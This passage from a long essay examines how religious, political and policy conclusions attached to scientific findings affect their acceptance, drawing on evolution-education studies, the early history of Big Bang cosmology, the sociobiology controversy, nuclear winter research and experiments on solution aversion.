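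### Conflict with God and conflict with a church

The same research group later developed a more detailed measure of perceived conflict, described in *A New Measure of Students' Perceived Conflict between Evolution and Religion (PCoRE)* (Barnes, Supriya and colleagues, 2021). Its 20 items separately measure perceived conflict between evolution and students' belief in God, their more specific religious beliefs, the teachings of their religion, and the beliefs of their religious community. The researchers gave the questionnaire to religiously affiliated students in 26 courses in 11 states, before the courses had reached evolution, and included 2,275 of them in their main models.

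Religiosity, religious affiliation, understanding of evolution and demographic background together explained 20% of the variation in how far these students accepted human evolution. Adding all four conflict scores raised this to 48%, while adding only the score for conflict with belief in God raised it from 20% to 46%. Differences in that score also accounted for about half of the statistical link between religiosity and lower acceptance of human evolution. Highly religious students who saw little conflict between God and evolution accepted evolution more than expected from their religiosity.

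The questionnaire's wording explains part of this success. Students said how far they agreed that their belief in God made it harder to believe that humans evolved from apes. Someone who finds a claim hard to believe probably doesn't fully accept it, so the item measures acceptance as well as conflict. The comparison with understanding is also a little unfair, because the test of understanding was much less reliable than the score for conflict with God (0.56 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect). An unreliable test predicts poorly even when what it measures matters.

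The beliefs of a student's religious community predicted acceptance much less well. Adding only the score for those beliefs raised the explained variation from 20% to 25%, and the score had no clear negative effect once the model included the student's own beliefs. This is a problem for the theory of identity-protective reasoning, which Barnes, Supriya and colleagues use to explain why students resist evolution. If students mainly wanted to stay in line with their churches, their churches' views should have predicted their acceptance better. The problem isn't decisive, because the items about the community don't measure what the student finds hard to believe, so they don't overlap with acceptance in the way that makes the items about God better predictors. A church may also have shaped a student's idea of God long before the survey.

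### Teaching that tries to reduce the conflict

Elizabeth Barnes, who led both of these studies, also interviewed biology instructors with the help of a colleague. She described the results to the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution. Most of the instructors at secular institutions avoided religion completely, and a few were hostile to it. Their religious students had arrived thinking that their religion had to conflict with evolution, and according to Barnes, they could go on thinking so because the instructors didn't discuss religion.

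Barnes and Sara Brownell, a biology education researcher at Arizona State University, recommend that instructors use "conflict-reducing practices." An instructor might give examples of religious scientists who accept evolution, as Darwin did when he cited Asa Gray. Instructors might also explain that science can't test claims about the supernatural, or tell students that they can decide for themselves whether to accept evolution.

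For a long time, researchers recommended these practices much more often than they tested them. *The impact of religious cultural competence on student acceptance and comfort learning evolution*, a project summary, reports at least 61 studies that recommended them. Only a third of those studies supported the recommendation with data, and almost none both measured students before and after instruction and used a comparison group.

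The early results were encouraging but easy to explain in other ways. Scientific American reported that the number of students who saw a conflict between religion and evolution halved after a two-week module, but only 60 students filled in the surveys. *Reframing biblical interpretation helps religious students accept evolution* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study at a private religious university where most students belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The instructors spent one day on ways of reading Genesis that fit with evolution and let the 186 students draw their own conclusions. By the end of the course, the students were more accepting of evolution, particularly human evolution, and as religious as before.

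But the students in that study also went through a unit on evolution, which might have raised their acceptance without any discussion of Genesis. Dolan describes no comparison group that could separate the two effects. The students became only slightly less literalist, and many still agreed with literal readings of the Adam and Eve story after their acceptance of evolution rose. Jamie Jensen, the biologist whose group ran the study, told Dolan that her team was still trying to explain why.

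Aini, Supriya and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education*, surveyed 6,719 students in 55 courses across 14 states before and after the courses covered evolution. They left the teaching unchanged and asked students afterwards whether the instructor had shown them religious people who accept evolution ("compatibility") and had let them make up their own minds ("autonomy"). They then checked whether students who reported more of each practice accepted human evolution more at the end, after adjusting for their acceptance at the start.

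Highly religious Christians who reported more examples of compatibility ended up accepting human evolution more. The examples made no detectable difference for less religious Christians, students of other religions or the non-religious. Aini and colleagues suggest this may be because the examples were mostly Christian, as they were in the courses the team observed. Autonomy was associated with higher acceptance in every group, including atheists and agnostics.

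These relationships were small. Each one-unit increase in reported compatibility was associated with a 0.04-point rise in acceptance among highly religious Christians, and each one-unit increase in autonomy was associated with a 0.08-point rise across all groups. Aini and colleagues conclude that instructors who want to raise acceptance will find it hard to justify leaving these practices out. That conclusion is too strong for an observational study with effects this small.

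The students also described their teachers at the same time as they reported their final acceptance. A student who has come to accept evolution may remember her instructor as respectful, while one who still rejects it may remember the same lectures as pressure. The researchers checked the students' reports against recordings and course materials from six instructors, and the majority view in each class agreed with the observers 92% of the time. This shows that classes as a whole described their teaching accurately, but it doesn't explain why two students in the same class gave different descriptions. Average ratings of autonomy also differed little between courses, so the link between autonomy and acceptance could come largely from differences between students who had heard the same lectures.

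Random assignment avoids this problem. In a study co-authored by Barnes and published in *CBE—Life Sciences Education* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 biology students to watch one of three videos about evolution. In one video, the instructor used no conflict-reducing practices. In the other two, the instructor used them and was either Christian or non-religious. Students who saw the practices perceived less conflict afterwards and accepted human evolution more than students who did not. The Christian and non-religious instructors were about equally effective.

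This study is the strongest evidence that weakening the perceived link between evolution and atheism raises acceptance of evolution. It also suggests that an atheist instructor can weaken that link. What the instructor said seems to have mattered more than whether the instructor was Christian, even though a Christian would be a living example of accepting both evolution and religion, and religious students might trust a Christian more. Still, watching a video for a study is a brief experience, and people who grow up in churches that oppose evolution will hear the opposite message many more times.

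The trial also only compared an account of evolution that reassures believers with one that doesn't. None of its videos had the instructor say that evolution disproves God, so its results don't show how much harm that would do. If most students already assume that evolution is atheistic, a professor who says so may change very little.

Barnes and Brownell have since reviewed ten years of this work in the journal *BioScience*. According to the RISE Center at Arizona State University, their article covers how instructors can address perceived conflict. Its title also refers to "resistance" to the practices. Barnes and Brownell developed many of the practices and ran many of the studies, and Jensen both developed and studied the lessons at her own university. Replications by researchers who doubt that the practices work would therefore be especially useful.

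### Collins, Dawkins and Sagan

Most adults never take a college biology course and hear about evolution from popular books and television instead. Richard Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist who wrote *The God Delusion*, is probably the best-known scientist to argue for atheism. Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, is an evangelical Christian who has argued that God worked through evolution.

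In a 2017 paper, Christopher Scheitle and Elaine Howard Ecklund reported an experiment within a nationally representative American survey. They gave some respondents a short description of Francis Collins or Richard Dawkins and his views, then asked how they saw the relationship between science and religion. Learning about Collins made people more likely to see science and religion as collaborating, while learning about Dawkins had no detectable effect.

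Scheitle and Ecklund suggest that people whose views are unexpected may be more persuasive. If people already assume that scientists are atheists, they learn something new from a devout scientist but not from an atheist one. That assumption would also explain how Barnes's students could think evolution was atheistic without any professor telling them so.

This experiment does not show whether Dawkins lowers acceptance of evolution, because Scheitle and Ecklund measured views about science and religion, not acceptance of evolution. A person might learn about Collins, decide that science and religion are compatible, and still believe that God made humans separately. Reading a short description of Dawkins is also very different from reading *The God Delusion* or watching him debate a bishop.

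Amy Unsworth and David Voas studied a more relevant outcome in *The Dawkins effect?* (2021), which examined celebrity scientists and changes in people's attitudes to evolution in Britain. The association between Dawkins and these changes differed between Catholics and Muslims, which a study that grouped all religious people together would have missed. There are good reasons to expect such differences. For example, the Catholic Church has long allowed its members to accept evolution, so a Catholic who hears Dawkins say that evolution excludes God can find a respected authority in her own tradition who disagrees. Many Muslims have no equivalent ruling to cite.

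But Unsworth and Voas's results are associations too. People who are already losing their faith may be more likely to read Dawkins, and others may know him only from sermons or newspaper articles that attack him. We can't tell from such a survey how the same people would have felt about evolution if Dawkins had written only about genes.

A worldview without God can also make evolution more attractive, at least briefly. In *Death and Science* (2011), Jessica Tracy, Joshua Hart and Jason Martens asked some participants to think about their own deaths. All participants then read a passage by Dawkins supporting evolution and one by the biochemist Michael Behe supporting *intelligent design*, the claim that life is too complex to have arisen without a designer. Thinking about death made people more favourable to intelligent design, less favourable to evolution, or both, regardless of how religious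 they were or their earlier views on evolution.

In the fourth of their five studies, some participants also read a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued that people can find meaning in life by trying to understand their natural origins. Thinking about death had the opposite effect on these participants. The researchers also found a reversal among natural science students, who may already have found meaning in evolution. They concluded that people thinking about death want an account of their origins that offers meaning and purpose, and will favour evolution if it seems to do so.

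Sagan's passage, like Tyndall's Belfast address, attached a conclusion to science without relying on a designer. The difference may be that Sagan offered readers something to replace what they stood to lose. If so, the message that their lives have no purpose may often be what puts people off evolution. Some atheists attach that message to evolution, and others, like Sagan, reject it.

I wouldn't be right to rest much on one passage, however.

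The effect appeared when participants had just been thinking about death, which is unusual in a biology lesson, and the researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards. Later work has also weakened the case for effects of this type. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, repeated a classic experiment on reminders of death in many laboratories and did not find the original effect.

### Is compatibility an attached conclusion too?

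Some biologists object that telling students evolution is compatible with religion replaces one philosophical conclusion with another. The best known, University of Chicago evolutionary biologist Jerry Coyne, criticised the National Academy of Sciences and the National Center for Science Education in 2009 for reassuring the public that faith and evolution are compatible. He wanted organisations to defend evolution without bringing in religion or atheism.

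Coyne also thinks the reassurance is false. In *Faith Versus Fact* (2015), he argues that religions make claims about what exists, as science does, but rely on faith, which is no way to find out whether those claims are true. He has compared citing religious scientists as evidence of compatibility to arguing that marriage and adultery are compatible because some married people are adulterers. In his view, Collins shows only that one person can hold two incompatible beliefs.

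Whether Coyne is right depends on what a teacher means by "compatible". She may mean only that common descent is logically consistent with the existence of some kind of God. That is hard to deny, since a God could have started life and let it evolve. She may mean that evolution gives no reason to doubt God's existence, which is much more controversial. Evidence can make a belief less probable without contradicting it, and many philosophers think that hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering count against a good and powerful creator. Or she may mean that God guided evolution, which is a theological claim.

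Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues defend something close to the first of these meanings. They agree with Coyne that evolutionary theory works without assuming a God, but deny that this rules out God's existence or influence. They describe evolution as agnostic, and argue that most scientists and philosophers of science think science can't address the supernatural. This last claim is philosophical, and Coyne would dispute it. Scientists can investigate some religious teachings, such as that prayer heals the sick or that a flood once covered the Earth.

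The dispute also affects what researchers count as acceptance. In their second survey, Barnes, Dunlop and colleagues reported that 70% of students accepted common ancestry, including the 3.6% who thought that God intervenes from time to time to shape or override evolution. If God overrides natural selection, then natural selection doesn't fully explain what happened, and Coyne could fairly say that the 3.6% accepted one part of the theory and rejected another. Teaching compatibility could raise acceptance of common descent while leaving people doubtful about natural selection.

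Other critics say that a professor's job is to teach the concepts, and that students can decide for themselves whether to believe them. In an interview with the National Center for Science Education, Barnes replied that instructors should not ignore religiosity when it predicts rejection of evolution better than anything else. (Her later research found that perceived conflict between religion and evolution was the strongest predictor.) Her reply is reasonable if instructors want their students to use evolution after the exam, but it doesn't settle how much philosophy they may teach to achieve this.

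Teachers can avoid much of the difficulty by describing the range of views without endorsing any of them. The nine descriptions in the 2020 survey would work well for this. In four of them, God created at least some forms of life separately, and a teacher can say plainly that the evidence is against those. In the other five, all life evolved, but God's role differs: God intervened, planned the process from the start, only set it going, may or may not have been involved, or played no part. The teacher can tell students that biologists hold several of these views and that common descent alone doesn't decide between them. This would include both Coyne's view and Collins's without requiring her to say that either man is right.

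Students are free to reject common descent, but the evidence for it is overwhelming. A teacher who tells them only that the choice is theirs could leave them thinking that biologists are undecided.

Researchers know less about this even-handed approach than about the use of religious role models. Aini and colleagues wrote survey items on a wider set of practices but dropped half of the items because they did not form clear scales. Their final measure of compatibility covered only examples of religious people who accept evolution, and they note that it can't show the effect of discussing the spectrum of views. They found a benefit among devout Christians from using such examples, which is the practice Coyne compared to adultery. Discussing the spectrum of views best answers his objection, but it still needs to be tested separately.

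## What happened to the Big Bang, sociobiology and nuclear winter?

Many students still connect evolution with atheism, more than 160 years after *On the Origin of Species*. Scientists have separated some later findings from the conclusions people attached to them. Cosmologists have mostly stopped arguing about whether the Big Bang is a version of Genesis, and zoologists use ideas from *Sociobiology*, which critics linked to the theories behind Nazi eugenics. Scientists still disagree about nuclear winter, which Carl Sagan tied to arms control from the start. As with the Victorian controversies, we can't observe how people would have received these findings without the attached conclusions, but we can check who resisted each finding, when they started, and what changed their minds.

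### Lemaître crosses out a sentence

The Big Bang finding is that the universe has been expanding and cooling for about 13.8 billion years from a very hot, dense state. It leaves open what, if anything, came before that state and why there is a universe at all.

The idea of the Big Bang came from Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist who was also a Catholic priest. In a short letter to *Nature* in May 1931, he suggested that the universe had begun as a single "atom" containing all its matter, which then broke apart. He ended his typescript by saying that believers might be glad to see how physics provided "a veil hiding the creation", but he crossed the sentence out before publication. In *Big Bang Cosmology and Religious Thought*, Luminet (2023) thinks Lemaître realised that readers would take it to mean that his theory supported Christianity.

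Lemaître had once been tempted to mix science and religion himself. As a soldier in the First World War, he wrote an essay on the opening verses of Genesis, and the Catholic writer Léon Bloy advised him to avoid *concordism*, the practice of matching scientific theories to scripture. He later distinguished a beginning from a creation. He held that the universe had a beginning in the sense that anything earlier would have left no observable trace, and that whether it had also come from nothing was a philosophical question astronomy couldn't settle. According to *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (Kragh, 2012), he said in 1958 that his theory left a materialist free to deny God.

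This caution did not win the theory many supporters. Most astronomers ignored it, with some reason, because there was hardly any evidence for it. One Canadian quoted in *Cosmology and the Origin of the Universe* (2017) called it "speculation run mad". In the late 1940s, the physicist George Gamow, who was not a Christian, worked out with two colleagues how nuclear reactions in a hot early universe could have made helium. Even so, Kragh (2013) reports in *What's in a Name* that only a small minority of physicists and no astronomers accepted the theory in the early 1950s.

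The Big Bang's best-known opponent was Fred Hoyle, a Cambridge astrophysicist. In 1948 Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold proposed the steady state theory, in which the universe has always existed and keeps looking much the same because new matter appears as the galaxies move apart. Hoyle told BBC listeners that this required only about one new atom a year in a space the size of St Paul's Cathedral. In a 1949 broadcast he coined the name "big bang" for the rival theories and complained that such a beginning was "irrational" because science could not explain it.

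A person could make that objection without caring about Genesis. But Hoyle also thought that a beginning in time implied a divine creator, and as late as 1982 he blamed his colleagues' enthusiasm for the Big Bang on an attachment to "the first page of Genesis". His own 1950 radio series and the book based on it ended with criticism of religion, which started a heated argument in Britain, but the series was still a huge success. *Georges Lemaitre and the Foundations of Big Bang Cosmology* (2020) contrasts the public's adulation of the steady state theory with the lack of support from professionals, though listeners may simply have enjoyed Hoyle's broadcasting.

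### The pope's address

In his address *The Proofs for the Existence of God* on 22 November 1951, Pope Pius XII told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that science seemed to have witnessed the moment when light and matter burst out of nothing. He concluded, "Creation, therefore, in time, and therefore, a Creator; and consequently, God!"

The pope was more careful than this sentence suggests. He said that the facts were not absolute proof of creation in time, that the theories needed further confirmation, and that the argument lay outside natural science. In effect, he admitted that he needed a bridge premise. Kragh still calls the address a misuse of cosmology, because it gave the impression that most scientists accepted what was then an unproven minority theory.

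Lemaître was alarmed because he knew the evidence was still weak and feared that astronomers would think he had invented the theory to defend his faith. Historians agree that he went to Rome in 1952, before the pope was to address the International Astronomical Union, but they disagree about what he achieved. Luminet writes that he consulted the pope's science adviser, Daniel O'Connell, and the Cardinal Secretary of State, and got the pope to leave Lemaître's theory out of the address. Gionti (2023) says in *God and the Big-Bang* that Lemaître met the pope himself but that nobody knows what they said.

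On 7 September 1952, the pope told the astronomers only that the human mind could become a spectator of events on "the very morning of creation". *Cosmology and Philosophy* (2025) credits Lemaître with correcting the papal position, but Kragh thinks the pope gave the same message less openly. Lemaître probably did persuade the pope to speak more cautiously, though the evidence for this is mainly the timing.

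### Moscow objected first

Resistance to the Big Bang began before the address, so the address is not a good example of a religious conclusion harming a finding. Hoyle had called the Big Bang irrational two years earlier, and the strongest resistance, which came from the Soviet Union, was older still. Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologue, attacked Lemaître by name in June 1947 and accused western cosmologists of reviving a fairy tale about the world's origin from nothing. Astronomers and physicists meeting in Leningrad in December 1948 condemned the expanding universe as a theory that promoted "clericalism". According to Kragh, between 1934 and 1958 Soviet scientists produced no models of the universe as a whole of the kind that western cosmologists discussed.

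The Soviet ideologues' doctrine went back to Friedrich Engels, who wrote to Karl Marx in 1869 that if the universe was running down, its original hot state had no explanation and so presupposed a God. Engels, the Soviet ideologues and Hoyle all shared the pope's premise that a beginning requires a creator. Atheists who accepted this premise had to reject the beginning. Lemaître denied the premise, but party philosophers still accused him of religious propaganda.

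The pope gave Soviet critics a better target. Soviet delegates stayed away from his 1952 speech, and two who had attended the congress later denounced theories in which matter comes into existence, including Hoyle's steady state theory. That theory described an eternal, infinite universe and was popular with western atheists, but it required matter to appear from nothing, which Soviet critics also considered religious.

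Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson settled the matter in 1965 when they reported faint microwave radiation coming from every direction in the sky. Gamow's colleagues Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman had predicted it in 1948 as the cooled remains of the early universe's light, at a temperature of about 5 degrees above absolute zero. Penzias and Wilson measured about 3 degrees. Steady state theorists could explain the radiation only by adding artificial assumptions, and by the late 1960s their theory had lost nearly all its support.

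Political attitudes to the Big Bang did not change in step with the evidence. The party's control over Soviet physics loosened after Stalin's death, so by 1962 Yakov Zel'dovich, a leading physicist in the nuclear weapons programme, could write that the universe had probably expanded from an extremely dense state. In China, the astrophysicist Fang Lizhi published a paper on the Big Bang in 1972, after the western dispute was over, and critics responded with about thirty papers against it, one of which called the theory "political opium".

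Physicists still draw opposite religious conclusions from cosmology. Stephen Hawking argued that his model of the early universe left no need for a God to start it. Maurizio Gasperini works on a model in which the universe had no absolute beginning, but he believes God created it.

### Wilson's last chapter

In 1975 Edward O. Wilson, a Harvard expert on ants, published *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis*. All but the last of its 27 chapters dealt with general theory and other animals. One of its main questions was why animals help others at a cost to themselves. William Hamilton had given an answer in 1964, which biologists call kin selection: a gene for helping can spread if the relatives who benefit are likely enough to carry it too. The condition is

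r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and r measures how closely the two are related. For full sisters r is one half, so a gene that makes an animal give up one offspring to let her sister raise three more will tend to spread.

The last chapter applied evolutionary thinking to human sex roles, religion and morality. Wilson suggested that it might be time to hand ethics over from philosophers to biology for a while. In *The New York Times Magazine* that October, he guessed that men would continue to dominate politics, business and science even if women had the same education and access to careers. He also warned readers not to assume that whatever is natural is right. He therefore rejected the most obvious premise linking his claims to conservative policy, but his guesses about society went far beyond anything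 he knew about ants.

Sixteen scientists, teachers, doctors and students from the Boston area, including Wilson's Harvard colleagues Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, criticised his book in *The New York Review of Books* on 13 November. In *Against "Sociobiology"* (Allen, Beckwith and colleagues, 1975), they placed it in a long line of biological theories about society which, they said, had supported sterilisation laws in the United States and eugenics in Nazi Germany. They also argued that Wilson had little evidence that particular human customs have a genetic basis.

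In *For Sociobiology*, Wilson (1975) called the letter "an openly partisan attack" on a political message that he said its signers had wrongly read into his book. He protested that, on the most important points, he had written the opposite of what they claimed. His critics later replied that such theories could justify aggression or male dominance whatever their authors intended, so his motives weren't the issue.

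Sociobiology's opponents attached the harshest political conclusions to it, and some wanted it to lose support. A writer in the radical magazine Science for the People recalled the group agreeing that "the erosion of academic support for sociobiology" was of the utmost importance. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, critics welcomed a philosopher's attack on Wilson's next book but complained that he had left out the social and political issues "at the heart" of the dispute. They evidently did not think a purely scientific or philosophical refutation was enough.

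The critics of sociobiology had some success. A defender of the field conceded that their criticisms had "gained wide currency", in a passage the critics quoted in The Harvard Crimson. They blamed the sensational publicity on a media campaign for Wilson's book, and said the campaign had begun with a front-page article before the book was published. In 1978 protesters poured water over Wilson's head at a scientific meeting, and Gould, who was on the platform with him, condemned them.

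For her 2000 history of the sociobiology dispute, *Defenders of the Truth*, the sociologist Ullica Segerstråle interviewed people on both sides. In her account, both Wilson and Lewontin had scientific and moral aims that they found hard to separate. Wilson, who had lost his Baptist faith, hoped biology would explain religion and give ethics a firmer basis. Lewontin thought reducing society to genes was bad science and served bad politics. She also describes how critics looked for the worst political use anyone could make of Wilson's text, then held him responsible for that use.

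Her account fits the documents better than Wilson's complaint that he was misread. He proposed that scientists take over ethics, so he should have expected people to discuss his own. But that doesn't mean his critics judged the evidence fairly. They could have rejected the guesses in his last chapter without bringing up Nazi Germany.

The work on animals was well received. In 1989, fellows and officers of the Animal Behavior Society voted *Sociobiology* the most important book on animal behaviour. Biologists tested kin selection on bees, birds and ground squirrels, where the results didn't affect anyone's view of marriage or welfare. Kin selection also had supporters across the political spectrum, including the British biologist John Maynard Smith, a former Communist who named it. When Wilson turned against the standard version of the theory in 2010, more than 130 biologists signed a reply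 defending it, in a dispute over mathematics and insects.

Wilson's claims about people had a more mixed fate. Many researchers now study human behaviour in evolutionary terms, but they usually call their field evolutionary psychology or human behavioural ecology, probably because the name "sociobiology" had become a liability. Scientists still disagree about how much of the difference between men's and women's careers evolution explains, partly because nobody can test the question by raising children without a culture.

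### Sagan and the warhead threshold

On 23 December 1983, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published a paper in *Science* on what nuclear war would do to the climate. In many of the wars they simulated in which several thousand megatons were exploded, dust and the smoke from burning cities and forests could block so much sunlight that land temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25 °C. Even 100 megatons exploded over cities might cause months of freezing temperatures.

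A nuclear winter calculation estimates how much soot stays in the air by multiplying four uncertain quantities: how much fuel is in the target areas, what share of it burns, what share of the burned fuel becomes soot, and what share of the soot rain does not wash out. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, the answer could be wrong by a factor of sixteen in either direction. The model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not represent winds carrying heat from the oceans to the land.

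Sagan publicised the nuclear winter results before they appeared in a journal. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* explains that he thought science alone would not persuade an American government in which some officials believed a nuclear war was survivable. On 30 October he wrote about the results in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with more than ten million readers. The next day he announced them to scientists and reporters in Washington, saying he wished he were only telling them a ghost story for Halloween, as Fellman recalls in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. His *Parade* article emphasised the worst case and did not discuss the caveats in detail, according to Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt*, a summary of a book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway.

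In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan argued that the world should reduce its arsenals below the threshold for nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. This policy conclusion depended on the finding that smoke cools the Earth, but also on there being a fairly sharp threshold and on the assumption that the superpowers would be no more likely to fight with a thousand warheads than with many thousands. A person could doubt the threshold and the assumption and still want deep cuts, because the explosions alone would kill millions.

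The Reagan administration avoided Sagan's conclusion without denying the finding, by attaching a different policy to it. In a 1985 report to Congress, the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might cool the climate, but argued that this made deterrence and missile defence more important. Powell, summarising Lawrence Badash's history of the episode, mentions the claim that the arms build-up would prevent nuclear war, "and thus nuclear winter".

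In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research also published in *Foreign Affairs*. Using a three-dimensional model with winds, seasons and heat from the oceans, they found that average summer cooling over northern land would be about a third of what the 1983 model suggested. They thought "nuclear fall" was a better description. They considered global apocalypse extremely unlikely but still expected severe damage to agriculture. They also found no basis for Sagan's threshold.

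### Did the critics object to the models or the politics?

Thompson and Schneider objected to both, but their objection to the policy followed from the model. If damage increases gradually with the amount of smoke, no particular number of warheads is safe. Schneider later became one of America's best-known advocates of action on climate change, so he is hard to dismiss as a hawk protecting the arsenal. Sagan and his colleagues also moved closer to his position. Their new assessment in 1990 predicted less cooling than their first main scenario, although the cooling was still severe.

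Other critics focused more on the politics. An opinion article published by the Independent Institute calls the hypothesis "politics disguised as science" and names Schneider among those who found flaws in it. But the flaws he found were in the estimates, and they are not evidence that anybody faked the estimates for political ends. In *Nuclear winter* (1988), the social scientist Brian Martin wrote that both proponents of the most serious version and their critics claimed the authority of science. He added that the proponents tried to distance themselves from politics, although a few of them spelled out what they took to be the policy implications.

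Badash's *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009) covers both the science and the politics, including what happens when scientists go public with worst cases. In *The Long Cold Nuclear Winter*, the historian Jacob Darwin Hamblin (2012), a former student of Badash, describes the book as full of its author's own "split allegiances" to scientific objectivity and moral principle. The description also fits Sagan, who believed that millions of lives depended on people hearing the result, but whose haste gave his opponents an easy way to attack it.

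In January 1991 Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. The smoke stayed low and the effects were mostly local, as he later acknowledged. Critics treated this as a failure of nuclear winter as well, though oil wells in a desert are a poor model of a burning city. Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 was better evidence for the theory, because sunlight warmed the soot and made it rise well into the stratosphere, where rain can't remove it.

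Recent estimates still differ greatly. In 2018 a group at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would reach the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. A 2022 study co-written by Toon estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. The two groups make very different assumptions about how much would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

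Congress asked for an independent assessment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties at every stage, from the explosions to the effects on people, and recommended that researchers compare their models systematically. It examined four scenarios, from a single explosion to large exchanges, but left out radioactive fallout. At the launch, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the Academies advised focusing less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's warheads, paid for the study, so a suspicious reader could see a motive here as well. Scientists are divided, according to the subtitle of Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025). A United Nations panel is due to report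 in 2027.

### What later evidence could separate

The microwave background separated the Big Bang from theology among astronomers because it tested the theory but not the religious conclusions attached to it. Lemaître and Hoyle could both examine the same radiation, whatever they believed about God. The theory's supporters also included a priest who refused to use it as an argument for God, an unbeliever, and a Soviet weapons physicist, a group too varied for anyone to explain the theory's success by their motives.

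In sociobiology, evidence separated the science from the politics only for claims that researchers could test on other animals. Most of the political conclusions concerned humans, and kin selection could be entirely right about bees without explaining why most chief executives are men. Good experiments on humans are hard to do, and the same people often argued about both the data and the politics.

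Of the three findings, nuclear winter is still the most closely tied to the policy conclusions attached to it. Only a nuclear war could test it decisively, and Sagan's policy argument depended on the size of the effect, so disputes about how much soot a war would produce also affected how many warheads seemed acceptable. Some of the leading researchers, including Toon, still campaign for disarmament. This gives people who distrust advocates a reason to discount the researchers' estimates, but the reason is weak when the critics work at weapons laboratories and may also be biased.

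Decisive evidence may persuade the public much less than it persuades scientists. In a 2012 American survey, about 39% of respondents agreed that the universe began with a huge explosion. Among those who heard the statement prefaced by "according to astronomers", about 60% agreed. The clumsy word "explosion" may explain some of the difference. But the difference suggests that roughly one American in five knew what astronomers had concluded and did not accept it, nearly half a century after the microwave background convinced astronomers.

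## Does an unwelcome remedy make people doubt the problem?

In 1985 the Pentagon accepted that nuclear war might cool the climate but rejected Carl Sagan's remedy for it. Other people seem to reject a finding along with its remedy. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay, researchers at Duke University, called this tendency solution aversion. Disliking a remedy is not evidence against the problem, but hearing about a remedy also gives people other information, and it is hard to design an experiment that excludes the effects of that information.

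### A carbon tax or a new technology

Campbell and Kay (2014) suspected that Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do because they are reacting to the remedies they usually hear about, most of which involve government regulation. An existing explanation was that the two parties differ in how much they fear climate change itself. *Solution Aversion* reports three experiments and one correlational study. The results of the correlational study fitted Campbell and Kay's explanation.

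Belief in a problem often correlates with support for a remedy, but the correlation doesn't show which causes the other. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked Americans about climate change and about either a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, in which companies buy and sell permits to pollute. Belief in climate change accounted for about 40% of the variation in support for the policy among Republicans, and about 15% among Democrats. Van Boven and colleagues pointed out that Republicans may oppose the policy because they doubt climate change, or doubt climate change because they oppose the policy.

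Campbell and Kay's experiments had 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*. In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. They then evaluated a proposed remedy that emphasised either regulation, such as a carbon tax, or the free market, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement claimed when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' expectations.

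These percentages count people whose own forecast reached a threshold, so a Republican who expected 3 degrees of warming was grouped with one who expected none. The experiment therefore shows that the remedy changed how much warming Republicans expected, which is a weaker result than Duke's summary that people "deny the problem even exists". Because the experiment compared two remedies, we also can't tell whether the carbon tax lowered Republicans' estimates, the free market raised them, or both.

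A second experiment concerned air pollution that harms the lungs. From the environmental studies together, Campbell and Kay concluded that Republicans' greater scepticism was partly due to a conflict between their values and the usual remedies. The lung damage experiment helps because the topic is less tied to party identity than climate change, so people are less likely to be repeating a position they learned from politicians.

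The last experiment tested whether liberals react the same way. Participants read about violent break-ins at people's homes, along with a proposal for either tighter or looser gun laws. Those who favoured gun control thought such break-ins were less frequent when the proposal was for looser laws than when it was for tighter ones. Without this result, one could argue that conservatives are simply more hostile to science.

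The experiments were small, though. If the climate experiment was the largest of the three, with 188 people divided equally between the parties and the two remedies, only 47 Republicans would have read about each remedy. The 33-point gap would then have a margin of error of about 18 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 15 to 51 points. Campbell and Kay said that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

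### Geoengineering

Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, and his colleagues ran a much larger experiment. They described it in a working paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, and published it as *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the Earth on a large scale to offset warming, for example by removing carbon dioxide from the air or spraying clouds so they reflect more sunlight.

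About 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people each read one of three news stories. In one, a body of scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions. In another, the same body called for investment in geoengineering, as a necessary and more effective alternative to even stricter limits. The third was about a town board that made property developers pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which Kahan and colleagues had assembled from two real papers. It reported that carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so emission limits then under discussion would not prevent disasters. Participants judged how convincing the article was, whether its authors were biased and whether its computer models were reliable. Kahan and colleagues combined these and similar answers into one score.

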